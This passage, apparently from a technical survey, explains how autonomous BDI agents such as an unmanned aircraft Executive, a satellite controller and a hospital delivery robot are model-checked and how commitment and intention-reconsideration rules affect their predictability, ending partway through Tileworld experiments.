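With these operators, "if the agent believes X, it never intends Y" becomes □(B X → ¬I Y). The designer of the hospital delivery robot could use this form to require that whenever the robot believes an item is a sedative, it does not intend to take that item to the children's playroom. The language has no expression for "for every item", so the designer would have to write out the requirement for each one.

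Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. People might judge a pilot in a similar way, by asking whether the decision was right given what the instruments showed. This property is also much easier to prove, because the checker does not need a model of the physical world. But the guarantee is weaker, because an agent that wrongly believes the road is clear can satisfy the property and still crash.

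### Separating decisions from control

Dennis and Farwer developed Gwendolen, a BDI language designed to work with the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends a NASA tool for checking Java programs. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the system as the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs. AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a special version of Java that can return to earlier choice points. Running the actual code avoids the risk of proving something about a simplified description that is not true of the program. It also makes AJPF slow, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the checking is done beforehand, so it does not slow the agent in operation.

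Vehicles and robots also need software that continuously adjusts motors or steering, which AJPF is poorly suited to checking. Dennis and colleagues therefore divide the system so that conventional controllers handle movement and a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. Engineers analyse the controllers with standard control theory. A layer of software between the controllers and the agent turns measurements into beliefs. For example, a fuel pressure reading might become the belief that a thruster is broken. To check the agent, Dennis and colleagues list the beliefs this layer can produce and have AJPF try the possible combinations.

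Dennis and colleagues used this division for a cruise-control agent. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars will not collide if they follow certain rules, one of which allows a car to accelerate only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Dennis and colleagues' agent also had the goal of driving at the speed limit. They proved □(A accelerate → B safe), so the agent never accelerates to meet this goal unless it believes the distance is safe. This property alone does not rule out a collision. Loos and colleagues' rules also require a moving car to brake when it is too close, and an agent that held its speed instead would still satisfy the property. The agent has a plan for braking, but the property does not cover it.

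Another example from Dennis and colleagues shows how proofs about beliefs can support conclusions about the world. A rescue robot searches nine squares for a survivor. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the survivor, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the survivor stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the survivor might move to a square the robot has already searched. Stating the assumptions separately lets a reader who knows nothing about the program judge whether they are realistic.

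### Checking an unmanned aircraft

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied the method to a simulated aircraft. Aviation rules assume that a pilot is on board, so they gave many of the pilot's decisions to a Gwendolen agent called the Executive. It takes the aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting at one airport to taxiing at another. It requests information in turn from seven subsystems, including air traffic control, the fuel sensors and a detector for nearby aircraft. This prevents them from overwhelming it with reports and reduces the number of states to check.

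Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties, based partly on the UK's Rules of the Air and partly on interviews with experts about good airmanship. Four of them, slightly simplified, are:

| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| Do not taxi without clearance | □(B taxiing → B clearance given) |
| Avoid an aircraft approaching head-on | □(B intruder → ◇B in emergency-avoid phase) |
| Check the fuel before taxiing | □(A start taxi route → B fuel level) |
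| Change route if airspace closes | □(B closure notice → ◇B diversion under way) |

Translating a rule into a property can omit part of the rule. The rule for a head-on approach requires pilots to turn right, but the property does not specify a direction. Webster and colleagues rely on a separate route planner to make the aircraft turn right, and they use the same formula for two other collision rules. The proof therefore shows that the Executive will decide to avoid the other aircraft, but someone still has to check that the planner chooses a safe route.

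The most informative result came from a failed property, which required the Executive to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level so that old readings would not build up. After 5 minutes 41 seconds and only 28 states, AJPF found a run in which the aircraft had landed and parked but the Executive still held a fuel belief. Webster and colleagues traced the fault through the program and found that the Executive received fuel readings at three points in the flight but deleted them at only two. With two fuel beliefs at once, the Executive might have approved a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly.

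They fixed the fault by adding one instruction to a plan and ran the check again. AJPF explored 365 states in 1 hour 58 minutes and found no errors. Simulated flights had missed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. A tester who thought to try a flight with too little fuel might have found it.

Another check showed how an environment model can be wrong. The Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, and checking this requires a model that includes positions and speeds. Webster and colleagues modelled one aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude. They varied the range of the Executive's detector from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and AJPF confirmed that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet apart.

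With the detector at 20,000 feet, the closest the aircraft came was 1,129 feet in this model and 820 feet in a more realistic flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding this turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the property still held when Webster and colleagues checked it again. The error was harmless because 820 feet is still a safe distance, but an error of the same size would have mattered if the model had shown a separation of 700 feet. Model checking alone could not have revealed the error, because AJPF treats the environment model as correct.

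More realistic models can leave some situations unchecked. If the detector can report only "intruder" or "no intruder", AJPF can easily try both at every step. In a detailed model, another aircraft might never approach head-on, so AJPF would never check how the Executive responds to one that does. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

### How quickly the states multiply

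Dennis and colleagues also checked an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines if a thruster breaks. They had already tested it in simulation and on physical equipment, but model checking led them to add plans for situations they had missed, such as a thruster breaking again after a repair. The table compares some running times from these checks with those for the aircraft and a vehicle convoy. The checks covered different properties and systems, so the times are only roughly comparable.

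| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster can break | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite, one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite, three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Aircraft, fuel beliefs | 365 | 1 hour 59 minutes |
| Convoy vehicle | not given | about 12 hours |

Allowing three thrusters to break gave the satellite about 500 times as many states. In that case, AJPF proved only that the satellite would either reach its position or believe that a thruster was broken. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to prove that it would recover from a break and still reach its position. They proved this for one thruster, but with three the calculation became too large to finish in a reasonable time.

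The convoy is a clearer example of how verification can limit adaptability. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. They proved, for instance, that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. But they had to leave out two procedures for handling delayed messages, one to keep the convoy safe during a short delay and one to break it up during a longer one, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included.

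One remedy is to check the parts of a system separately. AJPF cannot reason about time, so Kamali and colleagues used it only for each vehicle's decisions and another checker, Uppaal, for timing across the convoy. Uppaal took less than three seconds to check properties of a leader and three followers, for example that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The two sets of results can be combined because no property mixes beliefs with times, as "the vehicle believes within five seconds that it may join" would. However, Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal model by hand, so the timing results depend on how well it matches the code. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), Kamali, Linker and Fisher later added reasoning about the road space each vehicle occupies or intends to occupy.

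*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each part of a robot a contract and uses AJPF to check that the BDI agent satisfies its contract. Dennis and colleagues have also explored exporting models from AJPF to faster checkers. These methods make it feasible to verify larger systems, but every new sensor value or message can still multiply the number of states.

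### Calculating the chance of success

Archibald, Calder and colleagues point out that most verification of BDI agents checks yes-or-no properties, such as whether an intention completes. But a submarine's thruster may fail whatever the agent decides, so the submarine's designer needs to know how likely the mission is to succeed. The probabilistic methods that gave the best and worst results for the rover and the packing robot can calculate this likelihood, but they treated each belief as either true or false. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, extend the language Can to beliefs with varying degrees of support.

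In the extended language, each belief has one number for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it. The agent holds the belief only if the first number is larger. Archibald and colleagues' example is a robotic submarine that has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and report back. It can do each task at one of three depths. It sees better near the seabed, but seaweed is more likely to jam its thruster there.

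The submarine starts with 0 points of evidence that it has found the pipe and 3 points against. A scan near the seabed has a 90% chance of adding 5 points in favour. If it does, the score is 5 to 3 and the submarine believes it has found the pipe. A scan from the greatest distance adds at most 3 points. This gives at best a tie, so the submarine does not hold the belief, has no applicable plan for the survey and fails its mission.

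The submarine's chance of success therefore ranges from 0 to 0.81, depending on how it chooses its depths. The maximum, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, comes from scanning near the seabed and then surveying from further away, where the thruster has a 90% chance of continuing to work.

In this figure, the mission counts as a success once the submarine has sent its report, even if nobody receives it. At the best depth, the report has a 90% chance of getting through, so the chance that the submarine finds the pipe, keeps its thruster working and delivers the report is only 0.9³, or about 0.73. Archibald and colleagues also distinguish completing a program from achieving its intended effects. A designer who asked only whether the agent would finish its plan would overestimate how useful the agent was.

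Their tool, CAN-verify, accepts questions in a restricted form of English, such as what the maximum probability is that a belief will eventually hold. For the submarine, building the model took 170 seconds and answering a question took less than a second. For a drone checking patches of land for flooding, build time grew exponentially with the number of patches, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. To keep the number of states finite, Archibald and colleagues also exclude plans that call themselves.

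The results are only as accurate as the probabilities the designer supplies. The submarine's 90% figures are illustrative, and a real designer would have to estimate such figures from trials. If the thruster survived only 70% of surveys at the best depth, the maximum chance of completing the mission would fall from 0.81 to 0.63 with the same plans.

### Watching for broken assumptions

Designers can keep checking a proof's assumptions while the agent runs by using a run-time monitor, a program that raises an alarm if what happens in operation differs from what the proof assumed. In the convoy, for example, Kamali and colleagues assume that a vehicle always finishes adjusting its distance from the one in front within 15 seconds. A monitor could time each adjustment and warn the driver when one took longer, because the proved joining times might then no longer hold. Farrell, Ferrando and Xu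 propose monitoring BDI agents in operation.

A monitor can detect only violations that leave a trace in its data. If the aircraft's detector misses an intruder, its reports look the same as they would in an empty sky, so the monitor would need a second source of information to notice the error. An alarm is also useful only if someone can respond. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can take control at any time, but they also expect aircraft to need autonomy when communication with the pilot fails. The monitor would then have to trigger a fallback that the designers had prepared.

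*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes that the agent do its own model checking while it runs. Before choosing, the agent queries a probabilistic model to find out what each option might lead to. This could help it avoid options that look reasonable now but cause trouble later. But an observer would have to run the same queries to predict its choice, and errors in the model could lead the agent to choose badly.

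### Explaining choices to an observer

Even a correct proof may not help an air traffic controller anticipate what an aircraft will do next, but a BDI agent can report the beliefs and goals behind its choices. The Executive could explain that it turned because it believed another aircraft was approaching. Webster and colleagues consider explicit, explainable reasons for such high-level decisions crucial for certification. Dennis and colleagues add that these explanations would help investigators after an accident or near miss.

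Explanations can help people understand an agent's past choices and predict later ones. Suppose the agent that can go home by train, bicycle or bus explains that it took the bus because it was raining and no train was due soon. A neighbour can predict that it will take the bus again in the same conditions. But the neighbour cannot tell from the explanation whether the agent would prefer the train or the bicycle on a dry day when both were possible.

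Designers can also explain the properties they have proved. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating them into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check whether they match what the system is supposed to do. A pilot reading such a translation could have noticed that the property about head-on approaches left out the right turn. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) applies model checking to the agent's communication with people. In one example, it checks that an agent that believes it has parked will eventually add to its desires an event meant to draw a human teammate's attention to this.

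These are reasons to expect explanations to help people predict an agent, but they do not show by how much. Webster and colleagues and Dennis and colleagues base their claims on how the agents work, not on tests with pilots or controllers. Researchers could test this directly by asking two groups to predict an agent's next choice, giving only one group explanations of its earlier choices, and counting how often each group was right. The test would also need to include cases where the agent's beliefs were false, because a clear explanation based on a faulty sensor could make people more confident in a bad decision.

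An explanation can also be accurate and easy to predict when the agent's behaviour no longer makes sense. Webster and colleagues proved a property that requires the Executive to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. If anyone asked why the aircraft was still flying, the Executive could answer that it had not finished. It would give the same answer if the mission had become impossible, because the property does not allow it to give up. Webster and colleagues chose this strict version deliberately, but acknowledge that it may be better to let the agent abandon a mission it cannot complete.

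## Rules for keeping or dropping an intention

An aircraft that can never give up its mission is easy to predict, but most designers want an agent that can change its mind. An agent that does so constantly, however, gets little done and is hard for others to plan around. Bratman and colleagues described this tension in 1988. Plans save an agent from weighing every option again, but only if they are fairly stable. Because the agent makes its plans with incomplete information, it must also be able to revoke them.

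### Filtering new options

IRMA, the design that Bratman and colleagues proposed, runs two tests in parallel on each new option. The compatibility filter checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about options that fit and normally ignores the rest. The filter override is a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reconsiders the intention it conflicts with, though it may still keep that intention.

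The tests save time only if they take much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter could simply compare times and places, and they accept that a filter this simple will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through incompatible options. For example, a hospital robot that compared only times might accept two deliveries at different hours that both require the last clean blanket. A "clogged" filter blocks compatible options, such as a second delivery to the room next door on the same trip.

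Anyone who knows an agent's override conditions knows which events could make it reconsider. Predicting whether it will then change its plan is harder, because that depends on its deliberation.

### When ignoring an option is a mistake

Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations, two of which they divide further. They illustrate most of these situations with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

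| Situation | What Rosie finds | Does Rosie deliberate? | Was this the right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Someone has turned the contrast down, so no new tube is needed | Yes, and changes the plan | Yes |
| 1b | The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes, and changes the plan | No, deliberating cost more than it gained |
| 2 | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and keeps the plan | No |
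| 3 | There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse | No | Yes |
| 4a | The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | No |
| 4b | The spare is slightly better, but comparing would displace important work | No | Yes |
| 5 | An option that fits the existing plan | Yes, as usual | Not applicable |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan triggers the override, and bold when it does not. An extremely cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity, while an extremely bold one reconsiders only after finishing its plan.

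Skipping deliberation is a mistake only in situation 4a. In 4b, Rosie also installs the worse tube, but finding out that the other was better would have taken more effort than it was worth. For example, if the better tube would save ten minutes of maintenance, ignoring the spare loses eight minutes when comparing the tubes takes two, but saves twenty when comparing them takes half an hour. An agent that passes up a better option may therefore still be following a good rule.

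No override can avoid every bad situation. To deliberate only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent would need to know the result in advance, and then it might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. Designers therefore have to choose which mistakes to risk, since a more sensitive override produces fewer cases of 4a but more of 1b and 2. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair appears, even though this will sometimes waste time, but if all tubes are much alike, she should probably ignore spares.

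Bratman and colleagues also suggest that the agent could eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. To predict the agent's behavior, an observer would then need to know its history as well as its original settings.

### Persistent goals

An agent also needs a rule for goals that have become impossible or that nobody wants any more. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write essentially as follows:

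PGOAL(φ) = CHOOSE(later φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ [(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ)) BEFORE ¬CHOOSE(later φ)]

The agent has chosen that φ should come true later and believes that φ is not true yet. Before the agent gives up this choice, it must come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot to take a patient's lunch to room 12, and φ is "today's lunch is in room 12". If the robot drops the tray after the kitchen has closed, it can conclude that φ will never be true and give up. But if the patient goes home and the nurse cancels the request, the robot must still carry the lunch to the empty room, because delivery is still possible.

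Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow commitments that depend on other beliefs and goals. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in their course *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, show this as an extra condition q:

(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ) ∨ q) BEFORE ¬CHOOSE(later φ)

If q is "the nurse has cancelled the request", the robot may stop once the nurse cancels. However, Herzig and Lorini point out that the definition leaves q unspecified. If q were always true, the agent would have no commitment, so the definition makes an agent predictable only once somebody has specified q.

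Herzig and Lorini derive persistence without q, using rules about how events change beliefs and choices. In their logic, an agent keeps an unachieved goal after any event that was possible in its chosen futures, and may drop the goal only after an event that was not. To predict when the agent might drop a goal, an observer would have to know which events the agent had ruled out.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it, right after believing that one was about to do it. Munindar Singh found three problems with their theory, which Creel and colleagues try to repair:

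- An agent that has just rung an alarm cannot intend to ring it again, because a persistent goal requires believing that the goal is not yet achieved. Creel and colleagues add an expected outcome to the intention, so the second ring can be meant for people who have since come within earshot.
- An agent with two intentions must know in advance how it will interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues add a weaker kind of intention that does not require a complete plan.
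- Under certain assumptions, a persistent goal must eventually come true even if the agent does nothing about it. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude in their 1991 logic, which lets them attach different commitment strategies to it. In their notation, "inevitable" means in every possible future, and "optional" means in at least one. The expression p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. If I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will eventually come true, the three strategies are:

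**Blind:** I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ))

**Single-minded:** I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))

**Open-minded:** I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention once it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent may drop it once it no longer has the goal. The robot delivering lunch would behave as follows:

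| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lunch is in room 12 | May stop | May stop | May stop |
| The lift is out of order for ten minutes | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The lunch is on the floor and the kitchen has closed | Continues | May stop | May stop |
| The nurse has cancelled, and the robot drops the goal | Continues | Continues | May stop |

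The open-minded robot may stop in the third case because Rao and Georgeff's agents can have only goals they believe they can achieve. The entries read "may stop" because the formulas specify how long the agent must keep its intention, not when the agent must drop it. A separate axiom requires every agent to give up each intention eventually.

The Executive in the simulated aircraft followed the blind rule for its mission, and the sequencing agent at Sydney airport was single-minded about its schedule. A blind agent is the easiest to predict, because an observer only needs to know whether it believes it has finished. Predicting a single-minded agent also requires knowing what it considers possible, and predicting an open-minded one requires knowing its current goals. But of the three robots, only the open-minded one stops the delivery when the nurse cancels it.

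Designers can mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would give up the delivery if the nurse cancelled it, but would keep to its chosen route as long as the route seemed possible.

An agent is not committed to everything it expects to happen. In Rao and Georgeff's example, an agent intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but does not intend the pain. If the filling turned out to be painless, the agent would have no reason to seek pain in some other way. An observer can therefore ignore expected side effects when predicting what the agent will keep pursuing.

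Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, and that it will actually succeed if all its beliefs are true. This follows because no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent may drop one only when it believes it has succeeded.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same logic lets an agent intend only what it believes possible. A blind agent can therefore never come to believe that its goal is impossible. Under this logic, the robot standing over the spilled lunch would have to keep believing that it could deliver the lunch until it eventually believed it had. A real robot with a blind rule is more likely to keep trying until its battery runs out.

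Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these theorems are not as useful as one would like. The theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which resembles the third problem Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. The theorems for the other two strategies also depend on conditions the agent cannot control. Rao and Georgeff prove a further result for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their belief in success. They consider this reasonable in a world free of surprises, but surprises are a major reason agents need a rule for dropping intentions.

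### Commitment in programming languages

To follow the single-minded rule exactly, a program would have to work out whether any possible future leads to success. This could require the long search that plan libraries were meant to avoid, so programming languages use tests that need less computation.

*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) compares several languages using an agent that wants to quench its thirst. The agent adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has only bottled water left. AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop a whole intention whenever it cannot take the next step, so an AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst altogether. An agent written in Can, or in its successor CanPlan, may wait indefinitely for more soda. Sardina and Padgham designed a new language, CanPlan2, in which the agent gives up on soda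 and buys the water.

CanPlan2 keeps Can's declarative goals, written Goal(success condition, program, failure condition). On each cycle, the agent executes a step, takes in new events and then drops any goal whose success or failure condition it now believes. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts without such goals never ends a cycle with one. The proof doesn't cover procedural goals, which have no success or failure conditions.

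The designer has to write the failure condition, so in practice the agent believes a goal is impossible when its beliefs match a sign of failure the designer listed. For the lunch delivery, the condition might be "the lunch is on the floor and the kitchen has closed". If staff seal off room 12 for the day and the designer did not consider that case, the robot will not recognise that delivery is impossible. The designer can also list reasons for no longer wanting the goal, such as a cancellation by the nurse, and the robot is then open-minded about those reasons only.

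The thirsty agent switches to water because CanPlan2, unlike Can, restarts a stuck subgoal only if there is a different plan to try. Otherwise, the subgoal stays blocked, and the agent can look for another way to achieve the higher-level goal.

Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent will drop a declarative goal only for one of these reasons:

- It believes that the goal has succeeded.
- It believes that the goal's failure condition holds.
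- A higher-level goal that this goal served has succeeded or failed.
- The goal is stuck, and a higher-level goal has another plan the agent can use.
- The goal is part of a higher-level planning goal that has no solution.

They call this commitment "flexible single-minded" and place it between the single-minded and open-minded strategies. The list makes the agent more predictable because it limits when the agent can change its mind, much as a plan library limits what it can do. If the agent abandons the soda, an observer has five possible causes to check.

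The language still lets agents persist too long in some cases. If the shop had no water either, and the agent had no other way to quench its thirst, it would wait until something changed or a failure condition came true. Sardina and Padgham also acknowledge that an agent may keep retrying a goal if it always has a plan it can run, even though none of its plans achieves it.

### Habits of reconsideration

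These commitment rules do not specify when an agent should reconsider a goal that is still possible and wanted if something better turns up. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) considers this question for people. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she learns that the theatre has closed, she must reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible. If she learns that the play is even better than she thought, she has no reason to reconsider. The difficult cases are in between, such as when the tickets cost more than she expected or she hears about a string quartet playing the same evening.

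Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable, and saw no general reason to act on it once that view turned out to be wrong. Bratman argues that Davidson overlooks the benefits of stability. The theatregoer may already have arranged to meet a friend and booked a table nearby, so changing her plan would require other changes too. She would benefit from reconsidering only if the new option were better by enough to justify the effort of working this out.

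People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile; they rely on habits. For Bratman, a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough. Keeping a plan is reasonable if it results from such a habit, even when reconsidering would have turned out better. The long-term effects include how well people can coordinate. If a friend rarely cancels lunch, others are more willing to make plans with her, so predictability can help justify a habit of sticking to plans.

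This account faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. If someone follows a rule only because of its good consequences, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would clearly have better ones. Smart called this "rule-worship". Bratman responds by limiting when habits apply. A person must reconsider if doing so would obviously be worthwhile, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

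Edward McClennen argues for firmer commitment, using a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon and is capable of following through. The toxin causes some sickness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so drinking the toxin in the afternoon gains nothing. Someone who would then refuse cannot meet the billionaire's conditions. McClennen recommends a policy of drinking anyway, because people with this policy get the money. Bratman rejects this for people who reflect on their reasons, since they would see in the afternoon that drinking was pointless.

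But Bratman suggests that firmer commitment may suit artificial agents. Designers can build in whichever rule works best in the long run. They do not have to follow the rule themselves, and the agent does not have to justify it. A designer could therefore have good reason to build an agent that sometimes keeps a plan when dropping it would obviously be better.

Such an agent would be easier to rely on, but Bratman's argument has two limits. A rule with good average results may do serious harm in a single case, which matters more for an aircraft than for a lunch appointment. The argument also assumes that the designer evaluates the rule and the agent only follows it. If an agent adjusts its own override according to results, as Bratman and colleagues had suggested, it is evaluating the rule itself and may face a version of Smart's objection.

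### A nearly free test for better options

Bratman's account explains how to evaluate a habit of reconsidering intentions but doesn't specify one that a programmer could build. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024) proposes a test for the filter override.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had already used a simple test in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth a set number of points more than its current target. This works only for tasks with a score. Comparing how desirable two options are overall would work for more tasks, but Cariani objects that it would take almost as much computation as deliberating. Reconsidering after a fixed number of steps takes little computation, but it ignores what has changed, and how well it works depends on how fast the environment changes.

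Cariani instead compares options on individual factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one factor i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where dᵢ measures how good an option is on that factor, and τᵢ is the threshold for it.

Suppose the hospital robot knows each delivery's urgency, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its distance. The lunch has an urgency of 2 and is 60 metres from its destination. The designer sets the thresholds so that the robot reconsiders if a new delivery is more than 4 points more urgent or more than 40 metres shorter.

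| New delivery | Urgency | Distance | Gain in urgency | Metres saved | Reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sample | 8 | 150 m | 6 | −90 | Yes |
| Towels | 1 | 10 m | −1 | 50 | Yes |
| Medicine | 6 | 25 m | 4 | 35 | No |

The test works well for the blood sample, but it makes the robot stop to think about towels that matter less than the lunch. It also makes the robot ignore the medicine, which beats the lunch on both factors but passes neither threshold. Lower thresholds would catch the medicine but would cause more needless deliberation. The designer could add a factor that combines urgency and distance, but the more the test combines factors, the closer it comes to the full comparison that Cariani wants to avoid.

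The robot also can't respond to factors it can't learn about without much effort. If it would have to search the patient's records to learn that a delivery was critical, the delivery's importance could not trigger the override. Cariani accepts this limitation because only the most cautious agents should do complicated work just to decide whether to deliberate.

An observer who knows the factors and thresholds can predict exactly when the robot will reconsider, even if not what it will decide. It is less clear how well the robot would perform. Cariani calls for simulations comparing the test with other rules but reports none. The test is useful only when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation. Cariani expects deliberation to remain this demanding for open-ended tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation.

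### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising the agent's other plans to fit the new decision. If the robot drops the lunch delivery, it no longer needs to take the lift to the patient's floor. It should also stop believing that the lunch will be in room 12 at noon.

*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) presents a logic for such changes. It builds on a proposal by Yoav Shoham, in which a planner works with one database of beliefs and another of intentions. Strong beliefs, such as the robot's belief that the kitchen closes at two, do not depend on the agent's intentions. Weak beliefs are those that follow from the agent's strong beliefs and intentions together. The belief that the lunch will arrive at noon is weak because it assumes that the robot will deliver it.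 A nurse who relies on this forecast therefore relies on the robot's commitment as well as its information.

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, count an agent's beliefs and intentions as coherent as long as the agent can perform its intended actions with their preconditions satisfied. Suppose the robot intends to take the lift at 11:50, which requires a working lift. If it learns that the lift will be out of order until one o'clock, its beliefs and intentions are no longer coherent, and it has to revise them. The logic also covers cases where the agent adopts a new intention that conflicts with an old one.

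In this theory, an agent remains committed to its intended actions as long as its beliefs and intentions are coherent. Coherence alone therefore gives the robot no reason to abandon the lunch for an urgent blood sample, so it needs something like Cariani's test to make that switch.

Both logics adapt AGM, a standard theory of belief revision named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM sets general requirements, such as accepting the new information and not giving up beliefs unnecessarily. Van Zee and colleagues also prove a representation theorem, which links such requirements to a method of revision. In the classic version for beliefs, the agent ranks possible situations by plausibility and keeps the most plausible ones that fit the new information. Agents with different rankings can meet the same requirements but reach different conclusions, so an observer needs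 to know an agent's ranking to predict its revisions.

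## Experiments on how often to reconsider

Whether an agent should be bold or cautious depends on how fast its world changes and how long planning takes. Researchers have measured both effects mainly in Tileworld, the simulated grid of tiles and holes.

### Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) hypothesized that the best way to control an agent's reasoning depends on its environment. They made both the agent and the world adjustable so that experimenters could test this. The world is a grid with obstacles, and objects appear and disappear during a game. Cariani explains that the grid is an abstract version of an office where a robot delivers messages.

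The agent could choose its next hole by score alone, but Pollack and Ringuette also gave a formula that takes effort into account:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, t))

LV(h) is the "likely value" of hole h, a is the agent, and the sum covers each tile t needed to fill the hole. Suppose a 12-point hole is 4 steps from the agent and needs two tiles, which are 2 and 3 steps from the hole. Its likely value is 12 / (4 + 4 + 6), or about 0.86. A 6-point hole that is 2 steps from the agent and needs one tile, 1 step from the hole, has a likely value of 6 / (2 + 2) = 1.5. An agent using the formula would choose the 6-point hole.

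Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, removed the tiles, so their agent scores by reaching a hole. It always knows where all the holes are and plans a route to one at a time. Most later experiments used this simpler version, in which the experimenter controls two main quantities. Dynamism is the world's rate of change, measured as the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes. Planning time is the number of steps the agent stands still to make a plan.

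The result of a game is the agent's effectiveness, which is its score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. If ten holes worth 10 points each appear and the agent reaches six of them, its effectiveness is 0.6.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge give typical values for this world. The grid is 20 by 20 squares, and each hole is worth 10 points. A hole lasts between 240 and 960 world steps, and a new one appears 60 to 240 steps after the last.

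### When boldness pays

Kinny and Georgeff compared a cautious agent, which replanned after every step, with one that replanned after four steps and a bold one that replanned only after carrying out its whole plan. They ran five games for each combination of settings and averaged the results. The bold agent did best when planning took a long time, and the cautious agent did as well only when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

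Simple arithmetic explains much of this. The table shows how many steps an agent needs to reach a hole eight squares away if nothing changes on the way.

| Planning time | Replans after the whole plan | Replans every four steps | Replans every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

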